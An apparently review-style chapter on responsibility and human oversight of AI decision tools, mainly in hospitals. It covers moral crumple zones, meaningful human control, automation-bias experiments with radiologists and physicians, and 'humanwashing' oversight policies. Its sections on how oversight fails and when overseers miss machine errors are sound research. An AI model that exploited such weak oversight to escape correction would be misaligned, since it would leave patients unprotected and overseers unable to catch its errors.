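The remaining responsibility gap covers cases where developers, deployers and users all took proper care and the machine still hurt someone. Matthias notes that people already share the cost of blameless accidents, for instance through insurance or taxes. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, and they also make it easier for a careless organisation to claim that an accident it caused was blameless.

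### The moral crumple zone

People tend to blame somebody even when it is hard to say who was responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how this blame can fall on an operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

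Her main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979:

1. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed.
2. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away.
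3. Backup pipes could not deliver water, because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this.
4. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water. They inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps.
5. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium melted.

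Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse but objects to treating their actions in isolation, because others had designed the control room, ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filters, and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

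Elish means that in some automated systems, the rules leave the operator as the only part that can officially fail, which goes beyond the scapegoating that could happen after any accident. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then misreads a confusing situation, as happened before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, only the pilot has officially failed, because the autopilot met its standard.

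Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known about the malfunction except from patients who reported pain. A crumple zone is therefore more likely when news breaks quickly and the operator seems to have had a chance to act. This pattern comes from a few famous accidents and their mostly American press coverage, so it does not show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

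A sepsis alert could easily produce the same pattern. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies, the log records the nurse's click and its exact time. It may not record that managers had assigned the nurse too many patients, or that there had been many false alarms earlier in the shift.

### Four conditions for meaningful control

Engineers can try to prevent such mismatches before an accident. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system should have if people are to be responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. They illustrate the properties with self-driving cars and AI-based hiring, but the decision about fluids in Nevada can serve as a clinical test:

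- *An explicit moral domain.* People state where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can. The alert could evidently flag a patient with a dialysis catheter. The hospital would also have to decide whether fluids ought to follow automatically, or whether a physician must see such a patient first.
- *Compatible representations.* The people and the program need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. Hart would need to know whether the alert took dialysis into account, and the program would need some way to receive that information.
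- *Ability and authority that match responsibility.* Anyone who will have to answer for the fluids must be able to recognise the danger and have the power to prevent it.
- *Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.* Whoever made fluids the standard response should have been aware, at the time, of their responsibility for patients whom the rule might harm. After an injury, the hospital should be able to trace the treatment back to that decision.

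The third property is the most useful for assigning blame fairly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work on human–machine control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability includes a person's skill and information, as well as the tools and time available. Authority is how much control the person is allowed to exercise. People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over. A driver may have final authority over a self-driving car but be unable to use that authority well because they lost track of the road after an hour with nothing to do. A manager who approves an AI's hiring recommendations without examining the candidates has the same problem.

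Hart could recognise the danger but, by his account, did not have the authority to change the treatment. He could therefore be responsible for speaking up, and perhaps for refusing, but not for finding the right drug. The physician had the ability and authority to find the right drug. The charge nurse had authority over Hart's work, but the published account does not show how much the charge nurse knew about the catheter before repeating the instruction.

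If Hart had obeyed and the patient had suffered harm, the ordering would set an upper limit on his responsibility but not the exact amount. He refused, so one could argue that he had the power to refuse all along. But a nurse who must defy a superior to use a power has less of it than one whose hospital has granted it in writing, and a fair judgement would take that into account.

If this rule applies to everybody, a hospital cannot use it to escape responsibility by taking authority away from its nurses. The nurses would no longer be responsible, but the managers who took the authority away would be responsible for how they used it, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the system's ability and authority traced to the relevant people, including designers and managers. Ability also has to mean what a person could have done with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a radiologist who had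 plenty of time but never looked at the scan could plead ignorance.

Researchers from several disciplines developed the four properties through discussion rather than a trial. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and treat them as a matter of degree. They also warn that people can have full control of a system and still use it unethically.

### A mathematical description of the human's part

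Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human–machine arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. They model the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The human may also answer with an emergency stop, which ends the process without any output, but having this option does not make a query real.

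Let *x* be the case that the program receives, and *f* the human's way of answering questions. The three main types are:

| Type | What the human can do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish, or stop it | *g*(*x*), the same for every *f* unless the human stops the program |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, after which the program halts | *f*(*q*(*x*)), where *q*(*x*) is the question the program prepares |
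| Involved interaction | Answer many real queries, with no limit set in advance | Depends on a chain in which each answer can change the next question |

Mathematically, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, because the program turns the whole problem into one question for the oracle. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program may consult the oracle repeatedly.

A radiologist who can only sign or reject a drafted report is doing trivial monitoring. One who reads the program's marks and then writes the report is taking an endpoint action, and one who questions the program, corrects it and has it repeat the analysis is in an involved interaction. The vocabularies conflict over the first radiologist. Baum and Laux would place that person in the loop because no report goes out without a signature, but for Chiodo and colleagues the same person has no influence on what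 the report contains.

Their account bears directly on who is to blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver could take over but could not correct how the program classified what it detected, so Chiodo and colleagues count this as trivial monitoring. The program detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and later faced all the criminal liability.

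It is reasonable to hold the driver responsible for not watching the road, but much less reasonable to hold them responsible for a program that could not classify a person crossing outside a crosswalk, or for a warning that came too late to use. Chiodo and colleagues list five places where human–machine systems fail: the AI, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They oppose holding the human solely liable unless they acted maliciously or with serious negligence, and say that even then the designers should have built in safeguards.

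Giving people more influence can make blame harder to assign. After an endpoint action, an investigator can connect the result to one human answer, but in an involved interaction, the human's answers shape the program's questions, which in turn shape what the human thinks. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between human influence and the ability to explain who contributed what.

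Calling untraceable responsibility "unavoidable" may be too strong. The mathematics shows that more queries create more possible paths, but only an informal argument connects this to untraceable responsibility. If a program is deterministic and the hospital keeps a complete log, an investigator can rerun it with one human answer changed and see whether the result differs. This would not reveal how the program's questions influenced the human, which is probably the harder part of the problem.

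### Does having a choice make people feel responsible?

Designers can also limit an overseer's choices for safety. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's judgements of their own responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After the trouble began, the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

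A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Participants could select from six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. The overall difference was significant (p < .001), but the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Participants' sense of having caused the crash, and of having been able to foresee or understand it, also varied with the number of actions. Judgements about the developer did not change. According to the paper's summary, judgements about the AI did not change either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between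 the groups with one and six actions.

In this experiment, restricting people to one action also made their decisions faster and more accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI had left them only the correct action. Their performance did not improve significantly when they could still choose between two or four of the original six actions.

In the last round, no participant could have saved the drone, but those with two or more actions still felt more responsible than those with one. A designer could therefore keep overseers feeling responsible by giving them a second option that is no better than the first. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible.

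The participants were not professional overseers, and no real drone crashed. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were or how harshly others would judge them. For example, a nurse might feel guilty about a death she could not have prevented, and a manager might not feel responsible for a threshold he set.

### Separate people or the whole arrangement

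Kiener and the Cambridge chapter both look for people who can be responsible, even if there are many. Kropp and Renner argue instead that responsibility arises from the way people and machines work together, which they call co-agency, and does not belong to separate people or machines.

One case, condensed from two research projects on sensor-assisted psychotherapy, concerns Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. He may soon try a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, the wristband gives a gentle signal so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. The therapists depend on data processing they only partly understand. If his family used the signals to avoid every stressful situation, his anxiety could grow, even though nobody intended it. The device may also adjust its own thresholds as it collects more data.

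Kropp and Renner therefore think it ineffective to fix in advance how responsibility divides among people, organisations and technology. A list written when Noah received the wristband might indeed be out of date a year later. But they acknowledge a serious risk in their own view, which is that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else is responsible. They respond with seven guidelines:

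- keep the design open to revision
- watch for effects on other people and settings
- check whether changes in the system or its surroundings affect privacy and other protected interests
- allow for several causes, and keep validating the data and models
- look out for unintended consequences, such as dependence on the device
- take precautions against errors that spread through the system
- examine what the technology allows people to do or prevents them from doing

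These would probably make the wristband safer. None of them establishes whom Noah's parents should ask for an explanation if his condition gets worse. Kropp and Renner say they do not offer a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility.

The relational view is more convincing for investigating harm than for deciding who should answer for it. An investigator who looked only for a guilty individual at Three Mile Island would have found the operators and missed the control room design. But a family with a complaint needs someone to answer for the harm, and a diagram of the whole network would not meet that need. *From Fear to Framework*, which summarises another relational account of humans and AI, tries to serve both purposes. It examines who starts an action, what kinds of decisions people delegate, who can intervene and who remains answerable, and it keeps accountability with institutions.

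A clinic could combine the two views by naming one person to answer for the whole wristband, without claiming that this person caused whatever went wrong. Kiener's example of the lorry driver suggests that someone can owe an explanation without being guilty. If the clinic chose Noah's therapist, the therapist would need access to the device's settings and the power to withdraw it. Otherwise the therapist would become another crumple zone, taking the blame for a device they had little control over.

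## Does a named human overseer catch the machine's errors?

An overseer may miss most of a machine's mistakes even if the hospital has named the overseer, stated which ethical matters to judge, granted the power to stop a treatment and said who answers for harm. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine, though how often depends on their expertise, their time and how they receive the advice. They also reject correct advice, so a review can create errors as well as remove them.

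### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power.* The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone who works beside an assembly robot might need a stop button. For a program that assesses university applicants, the power to disregard its recommendation may be enough. A broken stop button gives no causal power, even if the worker believes it works.
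- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Some risks are impossible to judge without knowledge of social or cultural norms.
- *Self-control.* The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept, or whose job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles that hardly ever need help, may be unable to keep paying attention.
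- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other conditions and use the position to do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. Naming someone in a policy therefore isn't enough to make them an effective overseer, or even a responsible one. A radiologist with 20 seconds for each report, for example, lacks epistemic access.

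All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough, but they list many factors that help or hinder them. Accountability can do either, since a reviewer who has to explain decisions may pay closer attention, but one who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. Conflicting roles can distort intentions, for example when a manager must correct unfair hiring recommendations but has also been told to interview only the best candidates.

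*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, builds on these conditions and adds an account of how several people can share the work. They separate a task layer, where people and an AI system do a job such as reading head scans, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that job and intervene in it. The oversight layer should usually contain at least three kinds of oversight:

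- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects the program's finding on one patient's scan.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns. Developers or clinical safety officers look at results from many patients and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the hospital retrain the model.

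A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can override each instance and report the pattern to the safety officers. The single overseer that Sterz and colleagues describe would have to do all of this alone.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success. The least demanding is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the person must notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

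An overseer can fail at several points. The warning signs may not appear on the screen, or the overseer may overlook or misread them. Someone who reads them correctly may lack the permission or skill to act, and the available action may cost too much or come too late.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave a problem to the other, so naming more people can weaken oversight. They tested whether the template was usable but did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

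### When a review adds errors

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a fault among many outputs that are fine. The person can miss a real fault or see one that isn't there, and both mistakes matter when deciding whether a review is worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct ones, which creates 19 new errors. The result depends on how many of the 50 the reviewer catches:

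| Reviewer | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60%, overrides 2% of correct outputs | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Catches 30%, overrides 2% of correct outputs | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Catches 80%, overrides 6% of correct outputs | 10 | 57 | 67 |

A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors prevents 15 and adds 19, so the hospital would make fewer wrong decisions without review. Greater suspicion does not necessarily help, since the reviewer in the last row catches most of the errors but leaves the highest total of wrong decisions.

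Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If a program gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones, the reviewer must catch more than 38% of the errors for review to reduce the number of wrong decisions. If a better program made only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same reviewer would wrongly override about 20 correct ones. Even if the reviewer caught all 10 errors, there would be about 20 wrong decisions, compared with 10 without review.

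Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied recruiters working with algorithmic advice of varying quality and found that people are more likely to let the machine do the work when its advice is very good. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

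Counting errors gives each one the same weight, though they are seldom equally bad. If the program's errors are missed bleeds and the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans, preventing 15 missed bleeds is probably worth adding 19 unnecessary scans. The count also doesn't show who is harmed. A reviewer could lower the total and still leave most of the remaining errors with one group of patients.

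The 2% in the example is invented, but people do reject correct advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) observes that people often cannot tell whether advice is correct, so they follow wrong advice or override correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, which the public did in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

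### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies concerned healthcare. Because Romeo and Conti searched for research on automation bias or over-reliance, their review shows what makes the bias stronger or weaker but not how common it is at work.

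One of the studies, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly changed as follows:

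| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A study of 30 physicians reading electrocardiograms, also in Romeo and Conti's review, had similar results. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from about 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

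Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is a very high error rate, so these figures do not predict how many patients a real product would harm. A more reliable product would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also check it less. Sterz and colleagues point out that people tend to turn their attention elsewhere when a system has worked well for a long time.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

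Assessors scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a short summary of the trial, adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

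The average for the second group includes three cases with good advice, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points. But because no group worked without ChatGPT, some of the difference may come from losing useful help on three cases, and the trial cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by recording pathologists' judgements before showing them an AI's. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. The rate was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier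 medical research. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the AI's number pulled the experts towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The study's statistical model treats a pathologist's final answer as a weighted average of their first estimate and the AI's. If the pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the AI's weight is 0.5. In this model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one, which is sensible when the AI is right and harmful when it is wrong. Under time pressure, the AI's influence grew. The experts did not switch from right to wrong answers more often, but the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth.

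Besides automation bias, reviewers can err by favoring advice that fits what they already believe. Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found little or no general deference to the machine and pointed to this preference instead. In one, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. Among teachers with similarly low scores, they were more inclined to dismiss those with Moroccan-sounding names than those with Dutch-sounding names, introducing the unfairness that oversight should prevent.

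Another study in the review tested how people check an AI's recommendations when selecting job applicants. People who learned that the AI could make mistakes checked more thoroughly, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision made no significant difference.

### Inspecting electronics at Siemens

Controlled experiments with factory workers are harder to find. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes one at a Siemens factory with every available worker on one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes to label 200 images of electronic products as faultless or defective, or about ten seconds per image. All of them had help from an AI. Some used a black-box version that gave no reasons, while others also saw a heatmap marking possible defects on the product.

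Across 9,600 assessments, workers with heatmaps did better than those with the black box. The researchers measured the share of defective products that workers found, and balanced accuracy, which averages that share with the share of faultless products that workers correctly approved. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when defects are rare. In the invented example above, someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without looking would be right 95% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

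A heatmap probably helps because it gives the worker something specific to check in ten seconds. But Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with mammograms in which heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

The Siemens study compared two kinds of AI support, so it does not show how well the workers would have done without AI. The workers were also judging products and were not asked to consider whether a decision would hurt someone or treat them unfairly. Harm or unfairness may be harder to spot than a faulty solder joint.

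### What van Voorst found in hospitals

Anthropologist Roanne van Voorst has studied how doctors and nurses oversee AI in their daily work. In roundtables for a five-year research project, 121 doctors and nurses who use algorithms met 35 ethicists and software engineers. In the resulting commentary, *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2024), van Voorst calls it naive to expect clinicians to be effective overseers.

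One reason is that a few short courses cannot teach doctors and nurses, who trained for years in medicine, to judge how an algorithm works. They would have to keep learning as the technology changes, which is hardly possible when they already lack time for their patients. A professor of cardiology in the Netherlands told van Voorst that "trainings are being attended en masse to check off the checkbox" while doctors think about their next patient.

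The experiments partly support this view. The physicians in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training, but the training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. One study in Romeo and Conti's review found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much because they overestimated their understanding, while those with extensive knowledge had the most balanced approach. A short course could therefore do some harm if it raises people's confidence more than their ability.

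Workload can also keep overseers from catching errors. Managers often expect AI to save time, so they may leave less time for checking it. Clinicians also get new tasks, such as completing digital forms and dealing with false alarms. Van Voorst mentions doctors who have seen so many false alarms that they deliberately ignore them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment outside medicine, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work.

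Van Voorst's third concern is the uneven distribution of responsibility. If clinicians are expected to check the algorithm, its mistakes can look like their failure to check. Responsibility could gradually move from the people who design and buy the technology to the people who use it, who could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. One professor asked at a roundtable whether anyone would hold a weatherman responsible for a faulty forecasting algorithm, and why doctors should be different. Patients agree to be treated by doctors, which may justify a different standard, but it is still unclear who has the knowledge to catch the error.

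The commentary does not report how many participants held each view, and it also draws on research about judges and police officers. *Redefining intelligence* describes Van Voorst's hospital fieldwork, which examined a few workplaces in the Netherlands and Estonia more closely.

Dutch dermatologists used an algorithm that estimated the risk of skin cancer from photos of moles. It rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. The dermatologists knew this from pilot studies, and one explained that his real work begins when the computer gives an alarm and he investigates whether it is valid. When one photo got a high score, he zoomed in, said something was off and decided to see the patient in person. He and his colleagues could not explain how they knew when to doubt the algorithm, and one said, "You just know."

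Staff at an Estonian laboratory used AI to search blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. They agreed that a human should oversee it, but nobody van Voorst met questioned its results. The head of the department laughed at the idea that it could be wrong and said, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" The staff did not know how the algorithm reached its results or exactly what data it had learned from. They could not compare its work with their own, because no human had ever done the job.

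The laboratory staff had also overlooked an ethical question. The programmer had built the algorithm during doctoral research funded by a pharmaceutical company, which had asked for a tool to detect diseases for which it had or was developing medicines. People with other diseases might therefore benefit less from the research. The staff seemed to have forgotten this history or never to have known it. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, they lacked epistemic access both to possible errors and to the interests behind the algorithm.

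Van Voorst's observations show that "human overseer" can describe both a doctor who examines a suspicious result and a researcher who has no idea how to examine one. She acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the laboratory staff rarely saw patients. She does not claim that the Estonian algorithm made mistakes, and her research did not test whether the Dutch dermatologists' intuition was accurate.

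### Oversight in name only

An overseer who catches few errors may do harm as well as fail to help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green analyzes 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. As quoted in *Humanwashing*, he thinks these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

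Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program known to make mistakes. Staff object, and the managers answer that a nurse will review every output. This seems to answer the objection, although no one has tested whether nurses can spot the mistakes. The hospital then buys a program it might otherwise have rejected or asked the developer to improve. If a patient is harmed, the managers can say a nurse was in charge.

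*Humanwashing* compares the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It proposes asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. In support, it cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones.

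In its 2025 paper, the EDPS discusses 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Others concern the machine, the operator's tools and the operator's motives. The EDPS illustrates each with a case:

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, offered through a British health service, failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
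| People and machines naturally complement each other | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Operators can override the system in practice | Advisers in Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some managers discouraged changes |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it |
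| Operators want to protect the people affected | Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices without proper review, because management rewarded volume |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot establish how often oversight fails, but they do show that the four conditions can fail separately. The Polish advisers had too little practical power, the oncologists had too little knowledge, and the Australian staff had targets that worked against the people they were supposed to protect.

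In an experiment on fairness that the EDPS describes, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A hospital or factory might see the same result if it asked an employee to judge fairness but rewarded speed or output.

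### Where review helps

The critics are right that a human's presence is not evidence of effective oversight, but this doesn't mean oversight never works. The survey by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI reduced performance where the AI alone was better than people, but improved it where the AI was not. This fits the invented example, in which the same reviewer improves the results of a weaker program but worsens those of a stronger one. A doctor using AI can also do worse than the AI alone but better than an unaided doctor, as may happen in a hospital that won't let the AI decide by itself.

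Expertise in the task seems to protect people from AI errors more reliably than general knowledge of AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 professionals, most of them nurses, assessed wounds with the help of AI. Those who were trained in wound care, and those whose initial diagnoses were better, were less likely to agree with false recommendations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. The physicians' result conflicts with the Pakistani trial, possibly because the doctors, the cases or the form of the advice differed.

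Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. In the PreA chatbot trial, Tao and colleagues found no sign that specialists copied the chatbot's reports into their notes, but this does not show whether they caught its mistakes.

Changing how people receive advice can help too. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which participants relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think before accepting it, for instance by asking them to decide for themselves first. They liked this less than receiving an explanation, so an organisation that chose a system based on user satisfaction might choose the less safe one.

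*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a less demanding approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the Pakistani trial, each physician had six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating and a score for the advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

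The physicians in this trial had help finding errors from a score that averaged ratings by three other language models. This may work well for errors that researchers insert deliberately. But if all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it might be less likely to look further.

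## Which mechanisms make human responsibility explicit?

Before a machine is used to support decisions, an organisation can divide up responsibility for them and specify which steps a person must take. While a person is making a decision, software, training or better screens can help them judge it. After harm, logs, audits and incident reports can show what happened and who is accountable. Researchers have proposed many such mechanisms but tested few, and no test described below measured whether patients or workers suffered less harm.

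| When it acts | Mechanism | What it can help to settle | Evidence from its proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Responsibility matrix | Who reviews; who answers | Recommended in the literature; no test reported |
| Before use | Multilevel model for medical AI | Which organisations have duties | Literature review; untested |
| Before use | Steps that people may not delegate | Who decides, and when | Conceptual; untested |
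| Before use | Human Authority Index | Whether people can use their authority | Scenarios; untested |
| During a decision | Reflection machine | What to think about | Proof of concept; effect on decisions untested |
| During a decision | "Flight rules" for clinical AI | Who is in command; when to reduce automation | Experience from aviation; untested as a set in medicine |
| During a decision | Moral exercises | Which ethical matters to judge | Three pilots; effect on oversight untested |
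| During a decision | Changes to the overseer's screen | How to choose and discuss cases | One field study with eight overseers |
| After harm | Logs and robot recorders | Who or what did which step | Comparison with flight recorders; no test reported |
| After harm | Ethics-based audit | Whether the system meets stated principles | Theoretical analysis |
| After harm | Incident reporting | Who must hear of a failure and look into it | Fieldwork on related problems; untested |

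### Before the system goes into use

A responsibility matrix is a table with tasks down one side and people across the top. Each cell records a person's role in a task, such as carrying it out, approving it or answering for it. For a sepsis alert, the tasks would include setting the threshold, responding to alerts, looking for missed cases and explaining a death to the family. The main benefit is that unassigned tasks are easy to spot before anyone gets hurt.

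Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, found responsibility matrices among the proposals in 187 studies. Some matrices include non-human actors. Listing the program may help an engineer trace an error, but a program can't apologise to a family or pay compensation, so it should never be the only entry under "answers for". A matrix that names only people can also fail. If two managers share a task, each may leave it to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found with two overseers in hiring.

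Martinho and colleagues propose a broader division of duties, which they call a multilevel model. It has three levels:

- Clinicians interpret the system's outputs, use their own judgement and protect the patient's informed consent.
- Hospitals validate the system, watch for declining performance, audit its fairness and fit it safely into daily work.
- Regulators, policymakers and developers set standards, classify risks and monitor products after they reach the market.

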